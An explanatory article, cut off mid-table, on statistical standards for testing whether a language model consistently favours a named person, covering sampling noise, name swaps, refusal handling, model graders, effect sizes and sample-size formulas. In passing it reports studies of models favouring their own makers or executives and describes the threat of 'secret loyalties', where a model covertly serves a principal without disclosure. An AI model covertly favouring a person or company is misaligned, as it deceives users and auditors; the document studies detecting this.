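# Statistical standards for claiming that a language model consistently favours a specific individual

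## What the claim says and what could make it false

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt. People use these programs to shortlist applicants, compare politicians and summarise reputations. A model consistently favours a specific individual if it picks, praises or recommends that named person more often than their record warrants. It is easy to make this claim from a handful of screenshots, but testing it takes statistics, because a model's answers vary from run to run and many things besides the person's identity can affect them.

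In an invented case, an officer at a research foundation describes two equally qualified applicants, Helen Marsh and Colin Tubb, and asks a model which of them should get a grant. She sends the same prompt ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. The model picks Marsh eight times and Tubb twice.

### What ten answers can bear

The model builds each answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose "Helen" has a probability of 0.6 at the point where the name belongs, and "Colin" has 0.4. Ten runs will name Helen six times on average, but about one in six sets of ten runs will name her eight times or more. This variation is called sampling noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, two runs of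 the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

Switching off the randomness can exaggerate a model's lean. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. A model that leans 60–40 towards Marsh would then name Marsh ten times out of ten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so can shift the average that the test is meant to estimate.

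A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. Here the null hypothesis is that each name has a 0.5 chance of being given on every run. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation hold. For eight or more answers out of ten naming Marsh, it is 56/1024, or 0.055. If the officer would have been just as struck by eight answers naming Tubb, she has to count both possibilities, and the p-value doubles to 0.11. Neither figure is below the customary cut-off of 0.05.

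The 0.055 is not the probability that the model is neutral, though people often read it that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training. A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. The American Statistical Association issued a statement on this point, as Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reported.

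For size there is the observed share, 0.8, and its standard error, which estimates how much that share would typically vary from one series of ten to the next. For a share $\bar{s}$ out of $n$ independent answers it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n} = \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 10} \approx 0.13.$$

The usual 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here that gives 0.55 to 1.05, but a share can't exceed 1. The approximation needs more data than ten answers. An exact calculation gives 0.44 to 0.97. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe such an interval as the range of values that the test would not reject at the 0.05 level. The range includes both an even-handed 0.5 and 0.95, so the officer has learned very little from the ten answers.

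Suppose she keeps sampling, and 80 answers out of 100 name Marsh. The interval narrows to roughly 0.72 to 0.88, and the p-value drops to about one in a billion. Sampling noise is no longer a serious explanation. But Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption in the calculation at once, so a tiny one does not show which assumption failed. The "even chance" could be wrong because the model favours Marsh or because the prompt listed her first.

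That second possibility is plausible. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave small open models pairs of first names and asked which fitted a sentence better. In the five models with reported estimates, the odds of choosing the name listed first ranged from about 2.5:1 to 22:1. Even at 2.5:1, a model chooses that name about 71% of the time. If Marsh were always listed first, a model with this bias and no preference for or against her would name her at least eight times in ten runs about 42% of the time.

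### Taking the claim apart

To say that a model favours someone is to compare that person with others. The target is the person the model is said to favour, and the outcome is whatever the study counts or scores in each answer. A high outcome for the target means little without the outcomes for comparable people in the same situation.

The comparison can show that much of what looks like loyalty has another source. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment, when the cut would lift current earnings past the level that triggered the chief executive's bonus. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cuts 8.1 percentage points larger when the bonus was at stake than when it was safe. Models that reported to an outside auditor also recommended larger cuts, by 4.3 points, perhaps because a projected shortfall is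 a reason for caution whoever the model reports to. Only the remaining 3.8 points can be attributed to the reporting relationship, and that difference is not firmly established (one-sided p = 0.065).

A claim that a model "consistently" favours someone needs evidence from a range of wordings and tasks, not just many repeats of one prompt. It also needs evidence from more than one date, because companies replace and reconfigure their models. Related research on political bias supports testing this broadly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found the familiar left-of-centre lean when 66 models answered a Swiss policy questionnaire, but that lean did not predict how nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) raises the possibility that a measured lean may partly reflect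 cues in the input about who is asking.

The result can also depend on how researchers access the model and which version they test. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had GPT-4o assign either "GPT" or a rival's name to each word in a list of good and bad words. On the public website, it answered in GPT's favour on 90% of the words against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the programming interface, which most researchers use, the figures were 51% and 53%, no different from chance. Adding one line that told the model it was ChatGPT brought the preference back. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) measured how gently models discuss scandals at the companies that made them. At all four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest model was the least biased, so a finding from last year's version may not hold for this year's.

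The hardest part of the claim to establish is that the model favours "a specific individual". Helen Marsh has a woman's name and a rather old-fashioned one, and the models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested leaned towards women's names and towards names more popular in the 1980s than in the 2010s. A preference for her could therefore be a preference for thousands of people with similar names. It could also be a preference for her position. The chief executive in So and Imas's study, David Reyes, was invented, so no model could have had a prior opinion of him. In a follow-up, the favour depended on the recipient's role. The shift towards cutting was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the supervisor and 4.2 when it went to a fellow executive.

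When the individuals are real people, their fame can also affect the result. Lehr and colleagues ran their word task on the heads of three AI companies. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it favoured Sam Altman of OpenAI over Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 80% of the words. When it was told that it was the competing model, it still favoured Altman on 67%. The assigned identity therefore accounts for some of Altman's lead but not most of it, and the researchers suggest that the better-known executives started with an advantage. Sundar Pichai of Google did better than Altman with GPT-4o under either identity.

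### The quantity to estimate

These requirements fit into one formula. Let $t$ be the target, $c$ one of $m$ comparable people, and $q$ a prompt from a defined population $Q$. Let $Y$ be the outcome. Then the favour shown to the target is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\left[\, \mathbb{E}[Y(t,q)] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}[Y(c,q)] \,\right].$$

The inner expectations average over the model's random draws for a fixed prompt, and the outer expectation averages over prompts. Miller similarly treats the questions in an ordinary evaluation as a sample from a much larger, unseen set, because people want to know the average over that larger set.

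In a name swap, we keep the officer's prompt as it was, with Tubb listed second, and replace Marsh's name with each of three control names in turn, all of them other women's names. Suppose the true chance of being chosen over Tubb is 0.80 for Marsh and 0.78, 0.70 and 0.62 for the controls, whose average is 0.70. We do the same for three other tasks and treat the four prompts, weighted equally, as the whole population.

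| Prompt | Marsh | Average of three controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award a grant | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Hire a laboratory head | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Invite a keynote speaker | 0.58 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| Nominate for a prize | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.59 | +0.03 |

The officer began by comparing Marsh's 0.80 on the grant prompt with an even 0.50, a lead of 30 points. An average control in Marsh's place also leads by 20 points on that prompt, whether because of the slot, the gender of the name or something else in the set-up. Marsh's remaining ten-point advantage shrinks to three when the other tasks are included. Even on the grant prompt, one control reached 0.78, so Marsh barely stands out from women whom nobody suspected the model of favouring.

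The result depends on who counts as comparable and which prompts are in the population, so a claim that doesn't state both has no definite value to estimate. If the controls had been men, for example, $\Delta$ would have included any general preference for women, which would have looked like favour for Marsh.

An average can also hide inconsistency. A model that gave Marsh 12 extra points on the grant prompt and none on any other would have the same average of +0.03. There is no established rule for how many prompts must show the same preference before "consistently" is justified. It seems reasonable to report the spread across prompts and dates beside the average, and to use "consistently" only when the result doesn't depend on one or two prompts or dates.

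### The rival explanations

| Rival explanation | How it could yield eight out of ten for Marsh | Kind of test that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draws happened to fall her way | Many repeats of each prompt, with a confidence interval |
| Wording | Something in this one request suits her description | Many wordings and tasks, with the uncertainty calculated across prompts |
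| Order | The prompt listed her first every time | Both orders, equally often |
| Name surface | The spelling, tokens or associations of "Helen Marsh" attract the choice, whoever bears the name | Name swaps with many similar names, and the same name on unrelated people |
| Group | The model leans towards women, or towards older-sounding names | Control names from the same groups |
| Fame | The model's training text mentions her more often or more warmly | Controls who are equally well known |
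| True merit | Her record really is better | Identical records under swapped names; for real people, a standard of merit fixed beforehand from outside facts |
| Selection after the fact | Somebody tried many names and reported the striking one | A target named in advance, fresh data, and a correction for the number of names tried |

The alternative explanations weaken the claim in different ways. If the result came from sampling, one odd wording or a search through many names, the model may have no stable favour for the person. If it came from the person's gender or fame, the model does treat her better than some other people, which may be a serious fault, but it isn't favouring her as an individual. We use the term "person-specific selectivity" for the stronger claim, that the favour depends on who the person is and remains after accounting for name form, group, fame and relevant facts.

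True merit poses a different problem, because nobody can stipulate that two living politicians are equal in merit, as the officer could with her invented applicants. A model that describes the more accomplished politician more warmly may just be accurate.

Name surface deserves its row even though the evidence on it is mixed. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examines how unequally a model's token vocabulary supports different names. Bhetwal and colleagues, however, found that the number of tokens in a first name made little difference to whether their models chose it. Their result doesn't settle whether name surface matters, because length in tokens is only one part of it.

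### Why it matters, and what favour cannot show

A biased model can affect more decisions than a biased grant officer at one foundation, because it gives the same tilt to everyone who consults it. The beneficiary may also be someone with power over the model. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The actor, whom they call the principal, might be a state or an executive at an AI company.

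Their own summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, uses a stricter wording that requires someone to have "intentionally caused" the model to serve the principal. Under the first wording, measurements of favour are direct evidence about part of the definition, though non-disclosure still has to be checked against what the developer has published. The second wording also requires intent, which no number of answers naming Helen Marsh can establish.

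Finke and Casper faced this problem with companies rather than people. After preregistering their hypotheses, they tested 21 models on 206 negative news stories and found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers. They said the results do not show why. The measured effect would look the same under any of three explanations: the company might have trained the bias in on purpose, it might have done so by accident, for instance by training on employees' writing, which is probably favourable to the company, or the model might have developed the tendency without anyone steering it there.

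A model's favouring of an individual also does not by itself show that its developer intended it. When users found in 2025 that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering political questions, its developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended. Checking that explanation requires training records, system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and testimony from the people who wrote them.

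## Measuring favour and stating its size

The formula for $\Delta$ works with any outcome $Y$, but different outcomes can produce very different results for the same model. The officer could make the model choose between two applicants, have it rate each one separately, ask an open question and count how often each name comes up, or score the tone of what it writes about each person. She also has to decide how to handle refusals.

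### Choosing an outcome

A model forced to choose between equal records has to break a tie, so a slight lean towards one name can decide a large share of cases. In *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a woman's first name and one with a man's, and asked which candidate was better. He used 70 professions with ten job descriptions each and presented every pair twice, swapping the names the second time, for a total of 30,800 decisions. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of them. When the models rated each CV on its own from 1 to 10, the women averaged 8.65 and the men 8.61.

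His test concerns gender, not individuals, and the models date from May 2025 or earlier. But the gap between the two formats would matter just as much for a claim about Helen Marsh. A model could choose her over equal rivals well over half the time and still rate her only a few hundredths of a point higher. This favouritism would affect decisions at a foundation that asks the model to pick between two finalists, but would hardly change them at one that funds everybody rated 8 or above.

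The response format can affect the results as much as the names do. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, which used applications that differed only by name. None of the 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction for multiple testing, and the choice between rating and ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones. Investigators who try both formats and publish the one with the bigger gap will overstate the favour, so they have to fix the main outcome before collecting data.

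Measuring unprompted mentions comes closer to how many people use these models. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked models to list 50 real scholars in a field, each with a well-known paper. The outcome for any one scholar is the share of lists that include them. Because the prompt doesn't name the scholar, this measure can pick up favour that a direct question would miss, but it can't be checked by swapping in another name. The share also follows fame closely. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) found that three models reproduced highly cited researchers in co-author lists more often and more accurately than less cited ones.

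Free text is the richest outcome and the hardest to score. A model might recommend Marsh and Tubb equally often but call her "brilliant" and him "competent". Turning that difference into a number requires a scorer, which can have its own biases.

### When the model refuses

Researchers often exclude refusals before they analyse the remaining responses. This is harmless only if refusal does not depend on who the person is or on what the model would otherwise have written.

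Suppose the officer asks whether the foundation should fund an applicant, and runs the prompt 100 times with Marsh's name and 100 times with a control name.

| Answer | Marsh | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends funding | 54 | 54 |
| Advises against | 16 | 36 |
| Refuses to judge | 30 | 10 |

The model recommends Marsh and the control equally often, in 54 of 100 runs each. It refuses to answer 30 times for Marsh and 10 times for the control, so dropping the refusals gives recommendation rates of 77% (54 of 70) and 60% (54 of 90), an apparent favour of 17 points. The model does advise against Marsh less often, 16 times compared with 36 for the control, but it refuses more often instead.

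Whether that is favour depends on what happens after a refusal. Marsh has gained nothing if the foundation treats "I can't judge this" as a no, but she may have gained a lot if it passes the file to a sympathetic human. The officer can put limits on the difference in what the model would have recommended by filling in the refusals in the two most extreme ways. If all of Marsh's refusals would have been recommendations and all of the control's would have been rejections, she leads by 84 to 54. If it is the other way round, she trails by 54 to 64. So the difference lies between −10 and +30 points, and the data alone can't narrow that range.

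*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) measured how skipped cases distort results in a related task, inferring the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but it labelled only half of them. A conventional classifier was right about 90.0% of those same voters, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from skipping the hard names. The skipped voters were disproportionately older Black voters, which helped make Haiku's labels overstate the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years.

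Refusals can hide bad treatment as well as create apparent favour. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models about people with various mental health conditions, described as either American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. The usual filter deletes all 63 refusals before scoring. When the researchers put them back, none of seven automatic scorers identified the disparity. Several scored a polite refusal as unbiased, which made the treatment of North Koreans look better than it had with the refusals deleted. One word list seemed to register the gap, but only because it contained "can", which the software had split from "can't".

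Even finding the refusals takes care. In a second set of prompts, Kashif and colleagues found that Llama refused North Korean prompts 1.76 times as often as American ones. When the filter recognised only straight apostrophes, it missed 20 refusals written with curly ones, and the ratio fell to 1.15. Models also evade questions without using a standard refusal phrase. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) calls these "soft refusals" and checks its keyword detector against human annotators who could not see the study's other measurements.

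The problem also affects comparisons of named people. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked models to compare the candidates and warns that refusals might influence the scores. Its proxy for refusal was highest for GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models and lowest by far for Perplexity. If one model appears to favour a candidate more than another model does, part of the difference may come from how often each model refuses to answer.

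The remedy is to keep every run in the denominator, including refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports compliance, partial refusal and refusal, each as a share of all responses. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the bias in completed answers, with a third category for answers that open with a disclaimer. Both studies concern groups, but the same method works for one person and a set of controls. There is no settled rule for what to conclude when the measures give conflicting results. A cautious rule would be to claim favour only if it appears both among completed answers and across all runs.

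Refusal can also be the main outcome. *PowerBench* (2026) compares how often each of 24 models refuses matched prompts under two conditions. It averages the signed differences, so that opposite leanings in different models cancel, and separately averages the absolute differences. The distinction matters for broad claims that "AI models" favour somebody, because two models with strong and opposite preferences about Marsh would have a signed average near zero.

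### Scoring free text

A second language model can score thousands of descriptions cheaply, but it may share the bias under test. If Marsh's name leads one model to write warmer descriptions, it may lead another to give higher warmth scores, especially if the two were trained on similar text. The scorer would then rate a description of Marsh as warmer than an equally warm description of someone else.

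There is good evidence that names and labels can change a model's scores. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), the model gpt-oss-20b took on the personas of Spanish voters and reacted to posts attributed to one of three party leaders. It judged identical posts differently depending on the leader's name, and posts attributed to Santiago Abascal were penalised most. Few other results concern individuals, though this one comes from a single model playing assigned roles. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added labels describing the author to texts that models judged. The labels shifted verdicts by about 23% on average on one dataset and 18% on the other, and the models' explanations often omitted them. Labels giving the author's gender made little difference, so a model that ignores one cue may still respond to another. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026)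 found that model judges also react to labels that mark a text as their own work or another model's.

The obvious defence is to mask the name before scoring, along with pronouns, job titles and anything else that identifies the person. The placeholders can also bias the choice. When Rozado replaced the men's and women's names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", 12 of his 22 models significantly preferred "Candidate A". Once he alternated the labels between men and women, the models chose each gender equally often.

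Masking works less well for famous people, because a description such as "the founder of a rocket company who bought a social network" identifies the person without a name. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) notes that language models store extensive facts about named entities and recall the frequently mentioned ones best. Masking also leaves real differences in content. In the Spanish study, Abascal's posts received the lowest mean stance even without a name, at −0.35 against 0.28 for Alberto Núñez Feijóo and 0.47 for Pedro Sánchez. His gap from the other two was larger than any effect of attribution. The researchers isolated the effect of the name by comparing each post only with itself under different names.

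The same method can test a scorer for bias. The investigator gives it the same description twice, once under Marsh's name and once under a control name. Only the name differs, so any consistent difference in the scores is the scorer's own bias. If the scorer is biased, the investigator can mask more thoroughly, change the scorer, or at least report how much of the measured favour the scorer could have added.

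*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the more thorough validations of a model grader. It examines how older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, treat users whose names suggest different genders or races. It doesn't measure favour towards a person the chatbot is discussing. The researchers replayed the first message of real chats with different user names attached. For each resulting pair of responses, GPT-4o judged whether giving the first response to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

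At first they told the grader which response had gone to which group, and it flagged almost any difference as harmful. When they swapped the groups, it often flagged the same pair again, which is a contradiction, so they hid the groups from it. They also graded every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, to cancel position bias. They then subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

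The subtraction removes chance differences. Suppose a chatbot suggests engineering projects half the time and teaching projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of random pairs the man gets engineering and the woman teaching, and in another quarter it is the other way round. Counting only the first kind would show a 25% rate of stereotypes in a chatbot that pays no attention to names. With the subtraction, the rate is zero. For tone towards an individual, a similar score would be

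$$T = \Pr(\text{target's text rated warmer}) - \Pr(\text{control's text rated warmer}).$$

Eloundou and colleagues then compared the grader with crowd workers. On 50 pairs of responses for gender, the grader's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. In the racial comparisons, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names, where the grader and the humans agreed on the direction of the stereotype 42% of the time. The researchers concluded that graders from other companies didn't agree with people substantially better. That holds for gender, but on the Hispanic–White comparison the largest Llama model reached 0.69, twice GPT-4o's 0.34.

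A grader that works for one comparison can fail on another, so a good correlation over a whole dataset is not enough to support a claim about one person. The human check of the grader should include similar numbers of the target's and the controls' texts, mask names from the human raters too, and report the grader's error separately for each group. Otherwise, a grader that is accurate about everyone except the target could pass.

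### Four measures of size

Once every run has an outcome, the officer can state the size of the favour. On the grant prompt Marsh's chance of being chosen was 0.80, and the average for the controls was 0.70. Writing $p_t$ for the target's probability and $p_c$ for the controls', three common measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | $p_t - p_c$ | 0.10 |
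| Odds ratio | $\dfrac{p_t/(1-p_t)}{p_c/(1-p_c)}$ | 4.00 / 2.33 ≈ 1.71 |
| Cohen's $h$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_t} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_c}$ | 2.214 − 1.982 ≈ 0.23 |

The difference is the easiest measure to understand, since it means the model chooses Marsh ten more times in every hundred. The odds ratio compares the odds, which are the chance of being chosen divided by the chance of not being chosen. Here the model chooses Marsh only 14% more often (0.80 compared with 0.70), but the odds ratio is 1.71, which is easy to misread as 71% more often.

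Cohen's $h$ stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a fixed difference in probability is easier to detect. If the two chances were 0.99 and 0.89, the difference would still be 0.10, but the odds ratio would be about 12 and $h$ about 0.48. By a common convention, an $h$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the standard error of $h$ as $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of answers in the two conditions. With 300 answers for Marsh and 300 for the controls, the 95% interval around an $h$ of 0.23 runs from about 0.07 to 0.39.

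For ratings the usual standardised measure is Cohen's $d$. It divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation $s$, which describes how widely individual answers spread around their mean:

$$d = \frac{\bar{Y}_t - \bar{Y}_c}{s}.$$

When a study compares one mean with a fixed value such as chance, that value takes the place of $\bar{Y}_c$.

A very small p-value can accompany a modest effect, as in Rozado's hiring test. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,800 decisions, for which he reports a p-value below $10^{-252}$ and a Cohen's $h$ of 0.28, which he describes as small to medium. The p-value is so small mainly because there were so many decisions. If the models had chosen the woman in 57 of 100 decisions, the p-value would have been about 0.19, with practically the same lean. In the separate ratings, the difference of 0.04 points had a p-value below $10^{-57}$, but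 $d$ was only 0.09, and no single model's difference was significant after correction for multiple testing.

The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. Choosing the woman means not choosing the man, so 56.9% and 43.1% describe the same proportion. Measured against an even 50%, the difference is 6.9 points instead of 13.8, and $h$ is about 0.14 instead of 0.28. Rozado's figure of 1.32, which he labels "odds", is 56.9 divided by 43.1. The ratio between the woman's odds and the man's is 1.32 squared, or about 1.74. His test statistic also seems to count every decision twice. Testing one proportion against 50% gives a statistic of about 24 instead of 34, with a p-value still below $10^{-120}$. None of this changes his conclusion that the models leaned towards women, but readers can't compare effect sizes across studies without knowing which baseline each one used.

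### Why Cohen's d misleads for models

Cohen's $d$, which divides a difference by the standard deviation, was designed for data in which people differ from one another. *Effect Sizes*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the example of a half-point difference on a seven-point scale, which yields a $d$ of 0.25 when the standard deviation is 2 and 0.5 when it is 1. This adjustment is often useful for human raters, because the standard deviation shows how much opinions normally vary. When one model answers one prompt many times, the standard deviation mostly reflects how much randomness the software adds. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the standard deviation is near zero, and dividing by it can make any difference look enormous.

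Lehr and colleagues got an extreme value from their word task when they told GPT-4o that it was Claude and gave it words such as "me" and "them" instead of good and bad ones. The share of words that it matched as if it were GPT averaged 0.001, where chance would give 0.5, and the reported $d$ was −46.64. The numbers fit together if the standard deviation was about 0.0107:

$$\frac{0.001 - 0.5}{0.0107} \approx -46.6.$$

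When GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini, the mean was 0.058 and $d$ was −2.03. The two means are less than six percentage points apart, but one $d$ is 23 times the other. If every run had given the same answer, the standard deviation would have been zero and $d$ would have been undefined.

*Effect Sizes* puts the difference in height between young Dutch men and women at about 13 centimetres, which is a $d$ of about 2. On that scale, a $d$ of 46.6 would be a height difference of about three metres. GPT-4o's result was close to the maximum, but this is clearer from comparing 0.001 with 0.5 than from $d$.

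Less extreme values are harder to spot. In one of the same study's hiring tests, GPT-4o gave 5.17 out of 7 to a job candidate who had praised GPT and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. The difference was 0.18 before rounding, and $d$ was 0.76, close to the conventional mark for a large effect. Lehr and colleagues argue that such differences are statistically quite large because models use so little of the scale. Their argument is reasonable if the ratings are used to rank candidates, since a small but steady advantage can decide who comes first. But 0.18 points may not matter to an employer who interviews everybody above 4.

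Comparing a model's $d$ with a human one is riskier still. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, had models fill in a personality questionnaire about a job candidate whose sex was stated. Prompted in Korean, Claude Opus 4.5 rated women as more emotional than men with a $d$ of 2.04, about five times the 0.41 found in Korean people's descriptions of themselves. But *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that models' answers to survey questions varied only about half as much as people's. On one questionnaire, the median model's standard deviation was 0.55 times the human one. If the same ratio applied to Claude here, dividing its raw difference by the human spread would give a $d$ of about 1.1, nearly three times the human figure. Choi and colleagues also tabulate alternative effect sizes, so readers can check how much a result depends on the formula.

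### How much favour would matter

Given enough runs, almost any two names will show a statistically significant difference. The officer therefore needs to set a smallest effect of interest, the least favour that would matter to her, before she sees the data.

The best place to look for it is in the consequences. Suppose the foundation expects the model to compare Marsh with an equally good rival in 20 grant rounds a year, and the board decides that one extra grant a year is the least it would act on. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5 percentage points. In general, if $k$ is the smallest number of changed decisions that matters and $N$ is the number of decisions the model will influence, the threshold is

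$$\delta = k/N.$$

A model that advised on 200 such rounds a year would need a threshold of half a percentage point. For a chatbot that answers a million questions about a politician, one percentage point is 10,000 answers. The same measured favour can be trivial in one setting and serious in another, so a threshold borrowed from another study is a poor substitute for one chosen for the setting. *Benchmarks*, an online guide to effect sizes, also advises against taking the threshold from Cohen's conventional labels or from published findings.

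Some consequences are harder to count. *From p-Values to Practical Relevance* describes a consensus study in which Indonesian professionals gave their views to help set a threshold for research on child eyewitnesses. An investigator of political favour could similarly ask election officials or editors how much warmer a model's descriptions of one candidate would have to be before they would object.

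If the analysis uses an odds ratio, the threshold should still make sense in percentage points. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of code review, set a threshold odds ratio of 1.15 in its plan because anything smaller would change the share it was measuring by less than one percentage point. That conversion holds only near the study's baseline. An odds ratio of 1.15 raises a probability of 0.05 by 0.7 points and a probability of 0.50 by 3.5 points.

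Researchers sometimes choose a threshold only after seeing some of their results. *JudgeSense* (2026) treats changes below 0.02 in its consistency score as not practically meaningful, and states that its authors chose this value after seeing the first judge's results. Because the paper discloses this, readers can give the threshold less weight than one set in advance.

Claiming that favour exceeds the threshold requires a minimum-effect test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes this test. Showing that any favour is too small to matter requires an equivalence test instead. Suppose the officer collects 300 answers for Marsh and 300 for a control on the grant prompt, and the observed shares are 0.80 and 0.70. The difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about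 3 to 17. The interval excludes zero, so she can say that the model favours Marsh over this control on this prompt. But its lower end is below the board's threshold of 5 points, so she can't yet say that the favour exceeds the threshold. With 1,000 answers each and the same shares, the interval would run from about 6 to 14, entirely above the threshold.

The report should open with that difference and its interval, in units the board can use. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the same order for engineering research, with the absolute effect in natural units first and the p-value only as support. The officer might write that, on this one prompt, the model chose Marsh 10 percentage points more often than the control (95% interval 3 to 17, 300 answers each, no refusals), and that the board had set 5 points as the smallest difference that mattered. An odds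 ratio or $h$ can follow for readers who want to compare studies.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases that an automated search detected in models' decisions, and states each one as a raw difference in probability, which makes its size easier to see. The differences average 3.4 percentage points, and none exceeds 6.0. Only 35 of the 52 have 95% intervals that exclude zero.

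## Random variation between answers to the same prompt

The simplest test of favouritism asks a model once about each person and compares the two replies. Suppose the model would pick Marsh over Tubb on 60% of runs, and would pick a control over Tubb equally often. Single answers for Marsh and the control will then differ 48% of the time, and half of those differences will favour Marsh. About a quarter of such tests would therefore seem to show that the model favours her over the control, even though it treats them identically. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, raise the same objection to comparing single answers from before and after a change to the prompt.

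### Five out of five

A short run of identical answers can mislead too. Suppose the officer repeats the prompt and the model picks Marsh five times out of five. The standard error is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/5} = 0$, so the usual 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if five answers had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, use this failure as part of their case against the usual interval for small samples. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval. It contains every possible true chance that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error worked out from that possible chance and not from the observed share. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark that puts these intervals around its accuracy scores, gives the formula as

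$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of answers and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For five out of five this comes to

$$\frac{1.384 \pm 0.384}{1.768},$$

or about 57% to 100%. The eight answers out of ten that started the officer's inquiry give 49% to 94%.

The Wilson interval's lower limit of 57% is only slightly above an even chance. A model with no preference between Marsh and Tubb would give five answers all for the same person in one set out of 16, which is a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 48% to 100% and so includes an even chance. The two intervals differ because Wilson's is an approximation that can fall slightly short of 95% coverage, while the exact one never does and is usually wider than it needs to be.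 Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's for that reason. If a claim of favour depends on which interval is used, the investigator needs more answers.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on 80,000 simulated datasets with known success rates. Even with 100 answers, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer answers. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one stayed close to their stated coverage throughout. Miller recommends the usual formula for evaluations with many questions, where the methods hardly differ. Standard software such as SciPy computes Wilson's interval, so there is little reason not to use it for a single share at any sample size.

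### How many answers a comparison needs

To compare Marsh with a control, the officer needs enough answers about each of them to tell two shares apart. If the true chances are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of answers per name is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Miller's more general formula for comparing two models reduces to this one when all the answers come from a single prompt.

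| True chances | Difference | Answers per name |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 10 points | 291 |
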